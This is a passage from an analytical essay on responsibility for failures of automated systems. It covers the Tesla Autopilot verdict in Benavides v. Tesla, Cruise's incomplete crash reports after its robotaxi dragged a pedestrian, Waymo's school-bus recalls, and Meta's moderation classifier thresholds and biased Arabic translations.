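Angulo and Benavides Leon's family settled with McGee and sued Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In its later motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was speeding, looking at the floor and pressing the accelerator, and that no car in 2019 would have stopped with the accelerator pressed. Tesla said it had warned him repeatedly. It also argued that manufacturers cannot make a foolproof car, and that they will offer fewer safety features if they must pay whenever a reckless driver misuses one.

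The plaintiffs argued that Tesla could have foreseen McGee's carelessness and had made it more likely. According to Autopilot's manual, Autosteer was for highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers use it on Card Sound Road, even though the car's navigation system could identify the type of road. General Motors already confined its comparable system, Super Cruise, to suitable highways. Tesla replied that Super Cruise needed stricter limits because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel, and that under the SAE's guidance the driver decides where to use a Level 2 system.

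The plaintiffs also objected to how Autopilot checked whether the driver was paying attention. It measured force on the steering wheel, and McGee had been able to keep a hand there while looking at the floor. Third, they said the car had detected the obstacles without warning him or braking. Tesla said it had designed its emergency braking to prevent collisions with vehicles ahead in the same lane, and that the system could not have stopped the car for the side of a parked vehicle.

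Tesla's strongest argument was about causation. Drivers without Autopilot also pick up phones and run that stop sign. The plaintiffs' two main experts, Cummings and the engineer Alan Moore, admitted that McGee might have done the same in a car without it. But a driver who has to steer cannot look at the floor for long, so blocking Autopilot on that road would plausibly have kept McGee watching ahead. Cummings thought that if the December 2023 recall had come earlier, it would probably have prevented the crash, because McGee's strikeouts would have led to his suspension from Autopilot. Judge Beth Bloom let the jury weigh these opinions and remarked that Tesla would struggle to call longer suspensions useless after adopting them itself.

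Moore wanted to testify for the plaintiffs that putting beta software in a mass-produced car was a defect in itself. Bloom excluded this opinion because he had not explained what the car industry meant by "beta", how Tesla used the word, or why a beta version would be more dangerous than a finished one. The plaintiffs still had to show what was wrong with the design, whatever Tesla called it. Bloom did let Cummings discuss beta software, since Tesla had not challenged that part of her evidence.

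### How the jury blamed McGee most and punished Tesla

On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, with $70 million for Angulo and, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents. Tesla owes 33 per cent of the compensatory damages and all of the punitive damages, which the jury imposed on Tesla alone.

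| | Benavides Leon's parents | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compensatory damages | $59.0 million | $70.0 million | $129.0 million |
| McGee's 67 per cent | $39.5 million | $46.9 million | $86.4 million |
| Tesla's 33 per cent | $19.5 million | $23.1 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | Shared | Shared | $200.0 million |
| Tesla's total | | | $242.6 million |

The percentages divide responsibility for the victims' injuries. Punitive damages depend on how badly Tesla behaved, so a company with a minority share of the fault can still owe them. Under Florida law, the plaintiffs needed clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. For a car manufacturer, the courts require a reckless disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter". In the same verdict, the jury accepted much of Tesla's claim of operator error and made a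 finding close to misconduct against the company.

Before the trial, Bloom wrote that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had recklessly disregarded human life "for the sake of developing their product and maximizing profit". After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB had recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla did not respond, although there was evidence that it could have restricted Autopilot in this way. When a failure is framed as an experiment, product development is usually the excuse, but Bloom treated it as a possible motive for recklessness.

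It also mattered that Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders. Most people who die in Autopilot crashes are the drivers, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. In most states, a driver who was 67 per cent at fault could recover nothing from Tesla, even if a jury thought the design was defective. Because the victims were bystanders, McGee's fault reduced what Tesla owed them but did not cancel it. Blaming the driver therefore protects a manufacturer much better against claims by its own customers than against claims by other people on the road. California juries had cleared Tesla in two earlier Autopilot trials in 2023, both in cases brought by people who had been inside the car.

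Tesla could have paid far less. The plaintiffs had offered to settle for $60 million, as Fortune (2025) reported, and the company refused.

### The crash data and the appeal

Misconduct can be as damaging after a failure as before it. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding Autopilot data about the crash from the Florida Highway Patrol. Before the trial, Bloom rejected the claim that Tesla had withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith, according to Tesla's motion, but she allowed the jury to hear how it had handled the data. Tesla called this a sideshow and said the plaintiffs' lawyers had used it to suggest a cover-up.

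In October 2025, two months after the verdict, Bloom sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* recounts. An independent researcher had recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. The sanction weakens Tesla's complaint that the accusation was unfounded. But it came too late to influence the jury, and concealing data after the crash is not evidence of how safe the design was before it.

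Bloom refused a new trial in February 2026. She said the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had offered no new arguments (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stressed that the jury had found the driver primarily responsible. That is a weak objection to punitive damages, which do not depend on who caused most of the harm. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other business groups joined, makes a better case. It argues that Florida law does not allow punitive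 damages against a manufacturer that met all the industry's standards, and that the extra features the plaintiffs wanted had drawbacks. For example, a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may also brake for nothing and be hit from behind. Uber's engineers had the same worry when they programmed the one-second delay.

A Florida appeals court had reached a similar conclusion in February 2025 in *Tesla v. Banner*, another case about a fatal Autopilot crash. It ruled out punitive damages because the evidence indicated that Autopilot was state of the art and met all industry and regulatory standards. Bloom declined to follow that decision because she had more evidence that Tesla knew of the danger, that other manufacturers had avoided it and that Tesla could have done so too. The Eleventh Circuit could plausibly side with either court.

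The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The effect of that limit depends on which compensatory figure the court uses. Three times the full $129 million is $387 million, well above the punitive award. Three times Tesla's share is about $128 million, which would cut its total bill to roughly $170 million. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits the punitive damages to its share of the compensatory damages, and that this share should be reduced to $23 million. If it won both points, it would owe about $46 million, less than the settlement it refused.

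The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026. A Florida bill that would have limited the liability of makers of driver-assistance systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances died in a state Senate committee in March 2026.

### California and the names

California treated the product names as a possible offence whether or not they had contributed to a crash. In 2022 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" and with its descriptions of what the cars could do. Tesla replied that it had always told customers to supervise the car. In December 2025 the department adopted an administrative judge's finding that the marketing was deceptive. The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state, but the department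 first gave the company time to correct its wording.

Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving, and it then stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California. In February 2026 the department announced that it would not suspend Tesla's licences. Tesla still sued to overturn the finding of false advertising. The case changed the labels but required no change to the software. Britain has gone further and banned misleading self-driving terms by law.

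Buyers have also brought a class action over Tesla's promises about self-driving. According to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*, Tesla argues there is no proof that they all saw the statement at issue on its website. McGee's testimony shows why this can be a serious problem for the buyers. He had probably watched videos of people driving Teslas hands-free, but he did not think Musk's claims had affected his decision to buy the car.

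### Crash reports with the explanation blacked out

Outsiders can check a company's label for a crash only if they can see what happened. Since 2021 NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of the impact, including those that hurt or killed someone. Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 of these reports, about 85 per cent of the industry's total, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026). Lambert acknowledges that this share does not show that Tesla's cars are more dangerous, because its customers probably drive more miles with such systems than any other manufacturer's.

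Tesla has redacted the description of the crash in 99.9 per cent of its reports, calling it confidential business information, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their descriptions. Tesla also redacts the software version and whether the car was on a road where it had approved the system's use, a central issue in *Benavides*. Its competitors can evidently describe a crash without revealing much about their software, though a company may have a legitimate interest in protecting such details.

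Lambert matched some of the reports to local news stories by place, time and vehicle. In two cases from October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona, a Model 3 stopped in a live freeway lane with a driver-assistance system on, and other vehicles hit it. Both drivers died. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, notes that Tesla redacted the same three fields in both reports. The public therefore cannot tell whether the software or the driver stopped each car.

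### The crash in Katy, Texas

Sometimes the driver blames the software. On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, 76. The driver told police that he had passed out while using Autopilot, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. Three days later Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, wrote on X that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted him as saying that the car reached 73 mph and that the driver kept the pedal down even after the crash.

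The NTSB's preliminary report in July supported Elluswamy on the main point. The driver had switched on FSD (Supervised), but data from the car showed he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. Fortune (2026) took this to suggest that the software was not to blame.

The evidence for operator error is much stronger in the Katy crash than in Key Largo, where McGee had pressed the accelerator no more than 20 per cent of the way and the parties agreed that at least part of Autopilot was still working. But the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause at Katy. If the driver did lose consciousness, the pedal data would show that he pressed the pedal, but not that he chose to. Tesla redacted data in its reports, yet it published the pedal position and speed within days when they pointed to the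 driver.

### What Tesla deployed meanwhile

Tesla's driver assistance stayed on the road after the recalls and the verdict. Since 2016, NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations into Tesla crashes in which it suspected driver assistance was in use, with about two dozen reported deaths, according to Reuters' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home*. In March 2026, it escalated a separate investigation of FSD, covering 3.2 million cars, to the stage that can lead to a recall. The following month, the Netherlands approved FSD (Supervised) for its roads, and the Dutch regulator kept its safety review secret at Tesla's request.

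Tesla began carrying paying passengers in robotaxis in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, three weeks before the *Benavides* trial. At first an employee sat in the front passenger seat to monitor the car. In January 2026 the company began offering some rides without an employee in the car. If one of those cars hits somebody, Tesla will have no driver to hold responsible.

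## Cruise in San Francisco, 2023: how an incomplete report turned a crash into misconduct

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), began running a driverless robotaxi service in San Francisco in 2021. On 2 October 2023 one of its cars ran over a woman whom another car had just hit. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise had no driver of its own to blame. Its first statements blamed the other motorist, who had fled, and left out the dragging. By the end of 2024 Cruise had lost its driverless permits in California and admitted to filing a false report, and GM had given up on robotaxis.

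### How the car came to drag her

Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told officials and the press.

According to Exponent, the Cruise car and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light on Market Street. When the light turned green, both drove across the junction. The woman was on the far crosswalk, against the pedestrian signal. She had passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise car hit her 2.9 seconds after the first collision, at 18.6 mph, having begun to brake a quarter of a second earlier.

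The car ran over her and stopped for less than a tenth of a second. It then moved forward again with her underneath, reaching 7.7 mph, because its software was trying to pull over safely. The software was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to move to the outermost lane after a side collision. Just before the impact, the laser sensors used to track objects detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore calculated that she was beside the car and recorded a side collision.

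The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software kept looking for somewhere to stop. The car stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others, and the software never recognised that a person was underneath.

Exponent thought that a human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but that an attentive one would have felt the impact and not driven on. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), however, argues that the car had several possible ways to avoid hitting her, but failed to recognise that the Nissan was about to hit her. Exponent also listed this failure as a contributing factor, and concluded only that the collision "may not have been avoidable". But Cruise wrote in its announcement of the findings that its car "unavoidably struck her".

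The dragging was easier to prevent. *Lessons* points out that a safety driver could have kept the car still, and so could a rule requiring remote staff to approve any movement after it hit a pedestrian. Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one, and Cruise had removed the single safety driver from each car.

On its own, the technical failure fits the label "bug" fairly well, because an unusual sequence of events exposed a fault that engineers could correct. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly called it an "edge case", an extremely rare situation, at a meeting the next day. Safety and engineering staff had asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it, citing the cars' overall safety record, and Cruise kept running driverless cars with the same fault for about three more weeks.

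### What Cruise knew and what it told people

Quinn Emanuel reconstructed the following day, 3 October, from messages, meeting notes and interviews.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:16 a.m. | Communications staff, unaware of the dragging, draft a statement that the car stopped immediately after the impact |
| 3:45 a.m. | Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, tells colleagues that the car may have moved with the woman underneath |
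| 6:00 and 6:45 a.m. | More than 100 employees, including senior leaders, discuss or hear about the dragging |
| 10:30 a.m. | Cruise briefs NHTSA, but the video fails before the dragging and nobody mentions it |
| 11:30 a.m. | Cruise briefs California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) without mentioning the dragging |
| 1:40 p.m. | Cruise sends NHTSA the full video |
| 2:37 p.m. | Cruise files its first written report to NHTSA, which omits the dragging |
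| 3:30 p.m. | City police, fire and transport officials watch the full video, ask about the movement, and get a straight answer |

Cruise's leaders had a legitimate complaint about the early news stories, which blamed their car and left out the Nissan. But once they knew about the dragging, they decided not to amend their public statement. Communications staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately, and showed them a video that ended at the impact. Forbes revealed the dragging on 6 October, citing a local politician.

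Cruise planned to show officials the full video and let it "speak for itself". That worked with the city agencies, where the connection held. At the NHTSA briefing, the connection failed and the part showing the dragging was missing. The Cruise team did not mention it, although a company lawyer had called the dragging the "biggest issue" while preparing for the meeting.

Accounts differ on how much of the video Cruise showed at the DMV briefing. The department says the footage ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees present said they had played the full video, but one agreed with the DMV, and an examination of Wood's computer could not determine which account was correct. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services, got only a phone call that day. In a sworn statement filed with the CPUC (2023), its analyst said a Cruise employee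 had told her that the car stopped immediately, and that he had not offered her any video. The employee remembers offering it, and some internal messages support his account, but he agrees that he did not mention the dragging.

A bad connection cannot explain why the written reports left out the dragging. On its form, NHTSA asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise left the first report largely to a paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging. He also filed the second report a week later, stating that there was nothing to add. Cruise first included the dragging in a crash report on 3 November, when it filed an updated one at GM's urging. It had described the dragging in a recall report to NHTSA the day before. Yet NHTSA's *Consent Order* acknowledges that the agency had the full video before it received the first report, so Cruise had already supplied evidence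 that would expose any attempt to deceive it.

### Why California suspended the permits

California's DMV issues one permit for testing cars without a driver and another, called a deployment permit, for offering them to the public. A company also needs the CPUC's permission to carry passengers. San Francisco's city attorney had wanted stricter safety conditions before the CPUC let robotaxis expand, according to *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023).

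The car that dragged the woman was operating under the deployment permit. Cruise understood the DMV's collision form, which asks for a description of the accident, to apply only to test vehicles, so it concluded that it did not have to file one. On that reading, a company could give the department less information about a crash once its cars had moved from testing to serving the public.

On 24 October the California DMV indefinitely suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits, though Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives two separate grounds for suspending the deployment permit: the cars were not safe for the public, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In its order on the testing permit, the DMV treated the omission itself as a danger because the missing information made it harder for the department to judge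 whether the cars were safe.

Either ground might have been enough for the suspension, but the timing suggests that the omission strongly influenced the decision. The DMV received the full video on 13 October and did not suspend the permits that day. On 16 October its officials accused Cruise of misleading them, and a highway patrol official said they felt "punked". Even then, according to a Cruise employee, a DMV official talked about closing the matter before moving on to Cruise's expansion plans. The delay may also have occurred because the department needed time to study the crash. In a last call to the DMV's director, Vogt asked whether he really wanted to suspend a permit over a "human led accident".

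### Poor leadership or intent to deceive

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, arguing mainly that the company was unlikely to have hidden the dragging from the DMV while giving the video to NHTSA and showing it to the city. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials.

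That argument is persuasive about the plan for the meetings, but less so about what followed. Employees recalled colleagues saying that they were lucky the DMV had not noticed the dragging. Quinn Emanuel replied that relief after a meeting does not prove an intent to deceive before it. But anyone who felt relieved knew that the department had missed something important, and could have called it back that afternoon. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) adds that the contractors who monitored the cars remotely seemed to know of the dragging almost at once. Cruise did not question them until a week later, and the law firm could not interview the two who had described the car moving.

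Quinn Emanuel worked for both Cruise and GM and did not interview any regulators. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noted that the law firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but leaves out GM's.

In November 2024 Cruise accepted a harsher label. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. This seems to conflict with Quinn Emanuel's finding, although the charge concerned only the written report. Cruise made the admission as part of a bargain, a deferred prosecution agreement that lets prosecutors revive the charge if the company breaks the terms within three years, and no court examined whose intent it was.

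Prosecutors charged the company and announced no charges against individuals, whereas in the Uber case the operator was convicted and the company was never charged. More than 100 people at Cruise had heard about the dragging before the first federal briefing, so it would have been difficult to blame one of them for the omission. Nissenbaum's problem of many hands did not protect Cruise itself, because the company had the duty to report.

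### The penalties and the end of Cruise's robotaxis

Cruise first offered the CPUC $75,000 to settle. It eventually paid the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld information, Claims Journal (2024) reported. Federal authorities imposed larger fines.

| Authority | Date | Reason | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Unsafe cars and misrepresentation | Suspension of both driverless permits |
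| CPUC | June 2024 | Withheld information | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | Two incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million and two years of extra reporting, which NHTSA could extend by a year |
| U.S. Attorney's Office | November 2024 | False report meant to influence an investigation | $500,000 and a safety compliance programme |

These authorities fined Cruise a total of about $2.1 million, all for what it said or failed to say, not for dragging the woman.

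Cruise dealt with the bug and the misconduct separately. In November 2023 it recalled the software in 950 cars and developed an update that it said would have kept the car still after the impact. Vogt resigned that month. By January, 11 employees who had some part in the briefings had left, and Cruise had cut its workforce by 24 per cent. NHTSA's order required a plan for more objective crash reports, and regular reports on software changes and traffic violations.

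The CPUC kept Cruise's passenger permit suspended when it imposed its fine, NBC Bay Area reported. Cruise was restarting tests in Phoenix, Houston and Dallas when it agreed to NHTSA's order, according to CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty*. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition, and moved the work into driver assistance for its own cars. The suspension had kept Cruise from running a driverless service in its home city for more than a year, which probably made both problems worse, but GM might have stopped the funding anyway.

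### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has kept expanding while recalling its software several times. Early recalls followed collisions with a towed pickup truck and a utility pole. In December 2025 it recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because some had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, admitted a fault but presented it as part of a process of improvement, telling NPR that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better", as Michigan Public (2025) reported.

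Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November 2025, after Waymo said it had changed the software, and asked the company to stop driving near schools at drop-off and pick-up times, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district has documented 19 violations in all, including one in which a car set off while a student was crossing. Atlanta's schools have recorded six.

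In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo declared the repair complete. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that 2,895 vehicles are under review. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that this is nearly three-quarters of the cars Waymo owns. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March, though a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited. In October, Waymo was reportedly planning to increase its fleet fivefold, to 20,000.

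### Candour, severity or safety record

Waymo has been more candid in at least one comparable case. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA (2026), which opened an investigation, reports that Waymo notified it the same day. Cruise also contacted officials soon after its crash, starting about three hours later, but it left out the part they most needed to know. Even safety systems that protect people who report honest mistakes do not extend that protection to concealment.

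Severity probably mattered too, because the dragging was gruesome and showed that a Cruise car could fail to notice a person underneath it. But severity does not explain the fines. NHTSA handled the dragging and the school buses in much the same way, investigating while each company recalled its software. Its $1.5 million penalty against Cruise was for the incomplete reports.

The safety records are harder to compare. Cruise described the crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. That record is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one injury in 900,000 miles to one in 200 million. There is far more evidence about Waymo's system, which had passed 100 million miles by July 2025 (NHTSA, 2025). In a statement quoted by The Robot Report, Waymo says its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do, but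 this is the company's own figure and does not compare Waymo with Cruise. Waymo's long record may have made regulators more patient with it, but NHTSA also concluded from that record that earlier school-bus violations had probably gone unreported.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of candour because the two companies differ in too many other ways. The school-bus violations happened two years after the Cruise crash, in Texas and Georgia, where California's DMV has no authority. Alphabet has also kept funding robotaxis, whereas GM stopped. If Cruise had described the dragging on the first morning, the DMV could still have suspended its permits because the cars were unsafe, but prosecutors would have had no false report to charge.

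## Meta's content moderation: "technical errors", "mistakes" and the charge of neglect

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, relies on software to find posts that break its rules. The campaign group Human Rights Watch noted in December 2023 that more than 90 per cent of the content Meta judges to be in violation is found this way before anyone complains. When Meta removes the wrong posts, it usually speaks of bugs, technical errors or mistakes, while its critics have called some of the same failures bias, censorship or neglect. These failures are harder to investigate than a car crash because someone whose post disappears sees a short notice at most, and outsiders can't tell how many other people got one.

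### How a threshold produces errors

Meta uses programs called classifiers to give each post a score, roughly the estimated probability that it breaks a particular rule. Meta chooses a threshold, and the software removes or hides posts that score above it. A lower threshold catches more of the harmful posts but also more of the harmless ones.

Suppose users write 100,000 comments, of which 2,000 break the rules, and the scores are accurate. A thousand comments score above 80 per cent, and 900 of them are violations. Another thousand score between 40 and 80 per cent, including 600 violations, and another thousand score between 25 and 40 per cent, including 300. The remaining 200 violations are among the 97,000 comments that score below 25 per cent.

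| Threshold | Comments hidden | Harmless comments hidden | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 |
| 40 per cent | 2,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 25 per cent | 3,000 | 1,200 | 200 |

A manager who lowers the threshold from 80 to 25 per cent can predict that about 1,200 harmless comments will be removed instead of 100, but not which ones. Each removal is a mistake in the sense that the rules allowed the comment, but the total is not, because the manager accepted it in exchange for catching 900 more violations. That choice may be reasonable if the violating comments are likely to start a riot.

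Some errors, such as a wrong entry in a list of banned words, happen without anyone choosing them. There are also errors that somebody has decided to allow in a certain number. The word "mistake" covers both kinds, but Nissenbaum's objection to using bugs as an excuse applies even more strongly to the second.

### Palestinian posts in May 2021

In the spring of 2021, Palestinians protested against the eviction of families from Sheikh Jarrah, a neighbourhood of East Jerusalem. Fighting between Israel and Hamas followed in May. Facebook and Instagram removed many people's posts about these events or restricted their accounts.

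Meta, then still called Facebook, gave some specific explanations. On 5 and 6 May, a fault had stopped Instagram users from posting stories that re-shared other posts. It affected users worldwide, so it is poor evidence of bias. A few days later, users noticed that Instagram was hiding #AlAqsa from search results. The hashtag mostly referred to the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, but an outsourced worker had blocked it while copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group.

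Blocking the hashtag looks like an honest human error, but the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) attributed it to a lack of oversight. It recommended that Meta's own employees approve any terms that contractors wanted to block, and that Meta check new entries. Meta also made a mistake, arguably a worse one, by letting a contractor block the name of a major mosque without review.

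Meta had hired BSR after its Oversight Board, a body the company created to review its moderation decisions, recommended an independent inquiry. BSR's review, published in September 2022, found wrongful removals and missed violations in both Arabic and Hebrew. Meta had wrongly removed more content per user in Arabic than in Hebrew, and its software had flagged possible violations in Arabic at a much higher rate. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. BSR also suspected that the Arabic classifiers were less accurate for the Palestinian dialect, and that Meta had sent posts to reviewers who did not understand it.

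Wrongful removals left "false" strikes on people's accounts. These strikes reduced the visibility of their later posts and stayed unless the user appealed. Meta had also lost Hebrew-speaking moderators in the weeks before the crisis, so more incitement in Hebrew stayed up.

Nobody knew how many posts in each language broke the rules, so BSR could not say how many Meta should have removed or make a firm comparison between the languages. It did not treat the higher detection rate alone as proof of bias.

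### What "unintentional bias" leaves open

BSR distinguished intentional bias, in which a company deliberately treats some people differently, from unintentional bias, in which apparently neutral policies affect some people differently. It found no evidence of intentional bias at Meta but several instances of unintentional bias.

The rights groups that had campaigned for the review disagreed with BSR about intent. In a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022), they described Meta's censorship of Palestinians as "constant and deliberate". The digital rights group Access Now said BSR's findings proved that the censorship was "fundamentally biased". The findings support a charge of biased results but don't show that anyone at Meta intended them. However, BSR's failure to find intent is weaker evidence than it may sound, because BSR relied on interviews and on data that Meta selected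 and supplied.

Meta could also have easily foreseen some of the bias, because its policy on dangerous organisations was likely to affect Palestinians more than Israelis. The policy relied on American terrorist lists, which focus disproportionately on groups that identify as Muslim. It banned praise of Hamas even for what it did as the government of Gaza, and the penalties were unusually steep. Meta could therefore still have been negligent even if the bias was "unintentional".

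Meta promised to carry out ten of BSR's 21 recommendations and parts of four more, and to study another six. Its response to the review also stated that none of this was an admission. In its final update, Meta (2025) reports that it "fully implemented" 16, though it counts partly implemented recommendations as complete and had finished four of the 16 before the review came out. In November 2024, three and a half years after the crisis, it began sending Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect. It dropped a plan to track hate speech according to the group targeted, which would have made antisemitic and anti-Palestinian posts easier to count.

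### A lower threshold for Palestinians in October 2023

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, hateful comments surged on Instagram. Meta normally hid a comment when its software was 80 per cent certain that it broke the rules. According to a letter to Meta from the US senator Elizabeth Warren, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*, the company lowered this threshold to 40 per cent across much of the Middle East, and then to 25 per cent for the Palestinian territories. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Schechner et al., 2023) describes objections from employees in an internal forum for Muslim staff. One employee wrote that what Meta was saying and doing seemed "completely opposed".

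Meta's explanation was that more comments from the Palestinian territories broke the rules, according to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*. That would explain why more of them remained visible after the first change. But if the scores were accurate, a comment with a score of 30 per cent was equally likely to be harmless wherever it came from, yet Instagram would hide it if the writer was in Gaza but not if the writer was in Tel Aviv. If the software was worse at Palestinian Arabic, as BSR had suspected a year earlier, even more of the hidden comments would have been harmless.

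By BSR's definition, this comes close to intentional bias, because Meta deliberately treated people in one place differently, even if its purpose was to reduce abuse. Meanwhile, The Intercept (2023) reported that Meta had built a Hebrew classifier but was not using it on Instagram comments because it did not have enough data for the classifier to work properly.

Meta lowered thresholds for removing posts as well. The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision concerns a video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike at or near the Gaza hospital. Meta's software removed the video as too graphic, then automatically rejected the user's appeal because the classifiers' confidence score for the first decision was high. Meta restored the video, with a warning screen, only after the board took up the case. The board noted that Meta had accepted a greater risk of wrongful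 removals in Israel and Gaza to miss fewer violations. Two months after the attack, Meta had not returned the thresholds to their earlier level.

Meta withheld strikes when software removed copies of videos that its staff had already judged to break the rules, so that users would not lose their accounts over these removals. The board approved of this but thought it insufficient, because people still could not share evidence of possible war crimes.

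### "Palestinian terrorists"

The same month, Instagram users found an apparently unintended fault in the app's translation feature. One man's profile contained the word "Palestinian", a Palestinian flag and the Arabic phrase for "praise be to God". Instagram translated this as "Praise be to god, Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom." 404 Media reported that when he tried the Arabic phrase alone, Instagram correctly translated it as "Thank God".

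Meta apologised for "inappropriate Arabic translations" and fixed the problem, which it publicly called a bug. In an internal investigation, it attributed the problem to "hallucinations" by a machine learning system, according to The Verge's *Meta’s moderators can’t agree on how to deal with harmful content* (2023). That term does not explain why the fault occurred. Gabriel Nicholas, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, said in 404 Media's *Instagram Is Hiding Its 'Palestinian Terrorists' Translation Problem Inside a Black Box* that the system had probably learned to associate Palestinians with terrorism from text on the internet. He could not confirm this because Meta would not say which model it had used or what data it was trained on.

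If Nicholas is right, engineers would not find a faulty line of code, but they could have found the association by testing translations of ordinary Palestinian profiles before release. His colleague Aliya Bhatia pointed out that Meta's glitches kept affecting the same users and asked how the company had evaluated its models. One offensive translation is weak evidence of negligence, but Meta had received BSR's review the year before and so had good reason to run such tests.

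### Was the pattern systemic?

Human Rights Watch argued that individual glitches could not explain what was happening. It asked people worldwide for evidence of censorship of views on either side of the conflict and examined 1,285 reports from October and November 2023. It excluded posts it could not verify as peaceful. All but one of the remaining 1,050 cases concerned support for Palestinians.

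That ratio does not measure Meta's bias, because people chose whether to report their cases and Human Rights Watch's followers may have been more likely to support Palestinians. The group acknowledges that its sample may not be representative. The evidence for recurring errors is stronger. In hundreds of cases, Instagram or Facebook removed slogans such as "Ceasefire Now" as spam. Instagram also removed a picture of a dead man holding his dead daughter under its rules on nudity and sexual activity, although both were clothed. More than 300 people could not appeal against the restrictions on their accounts.

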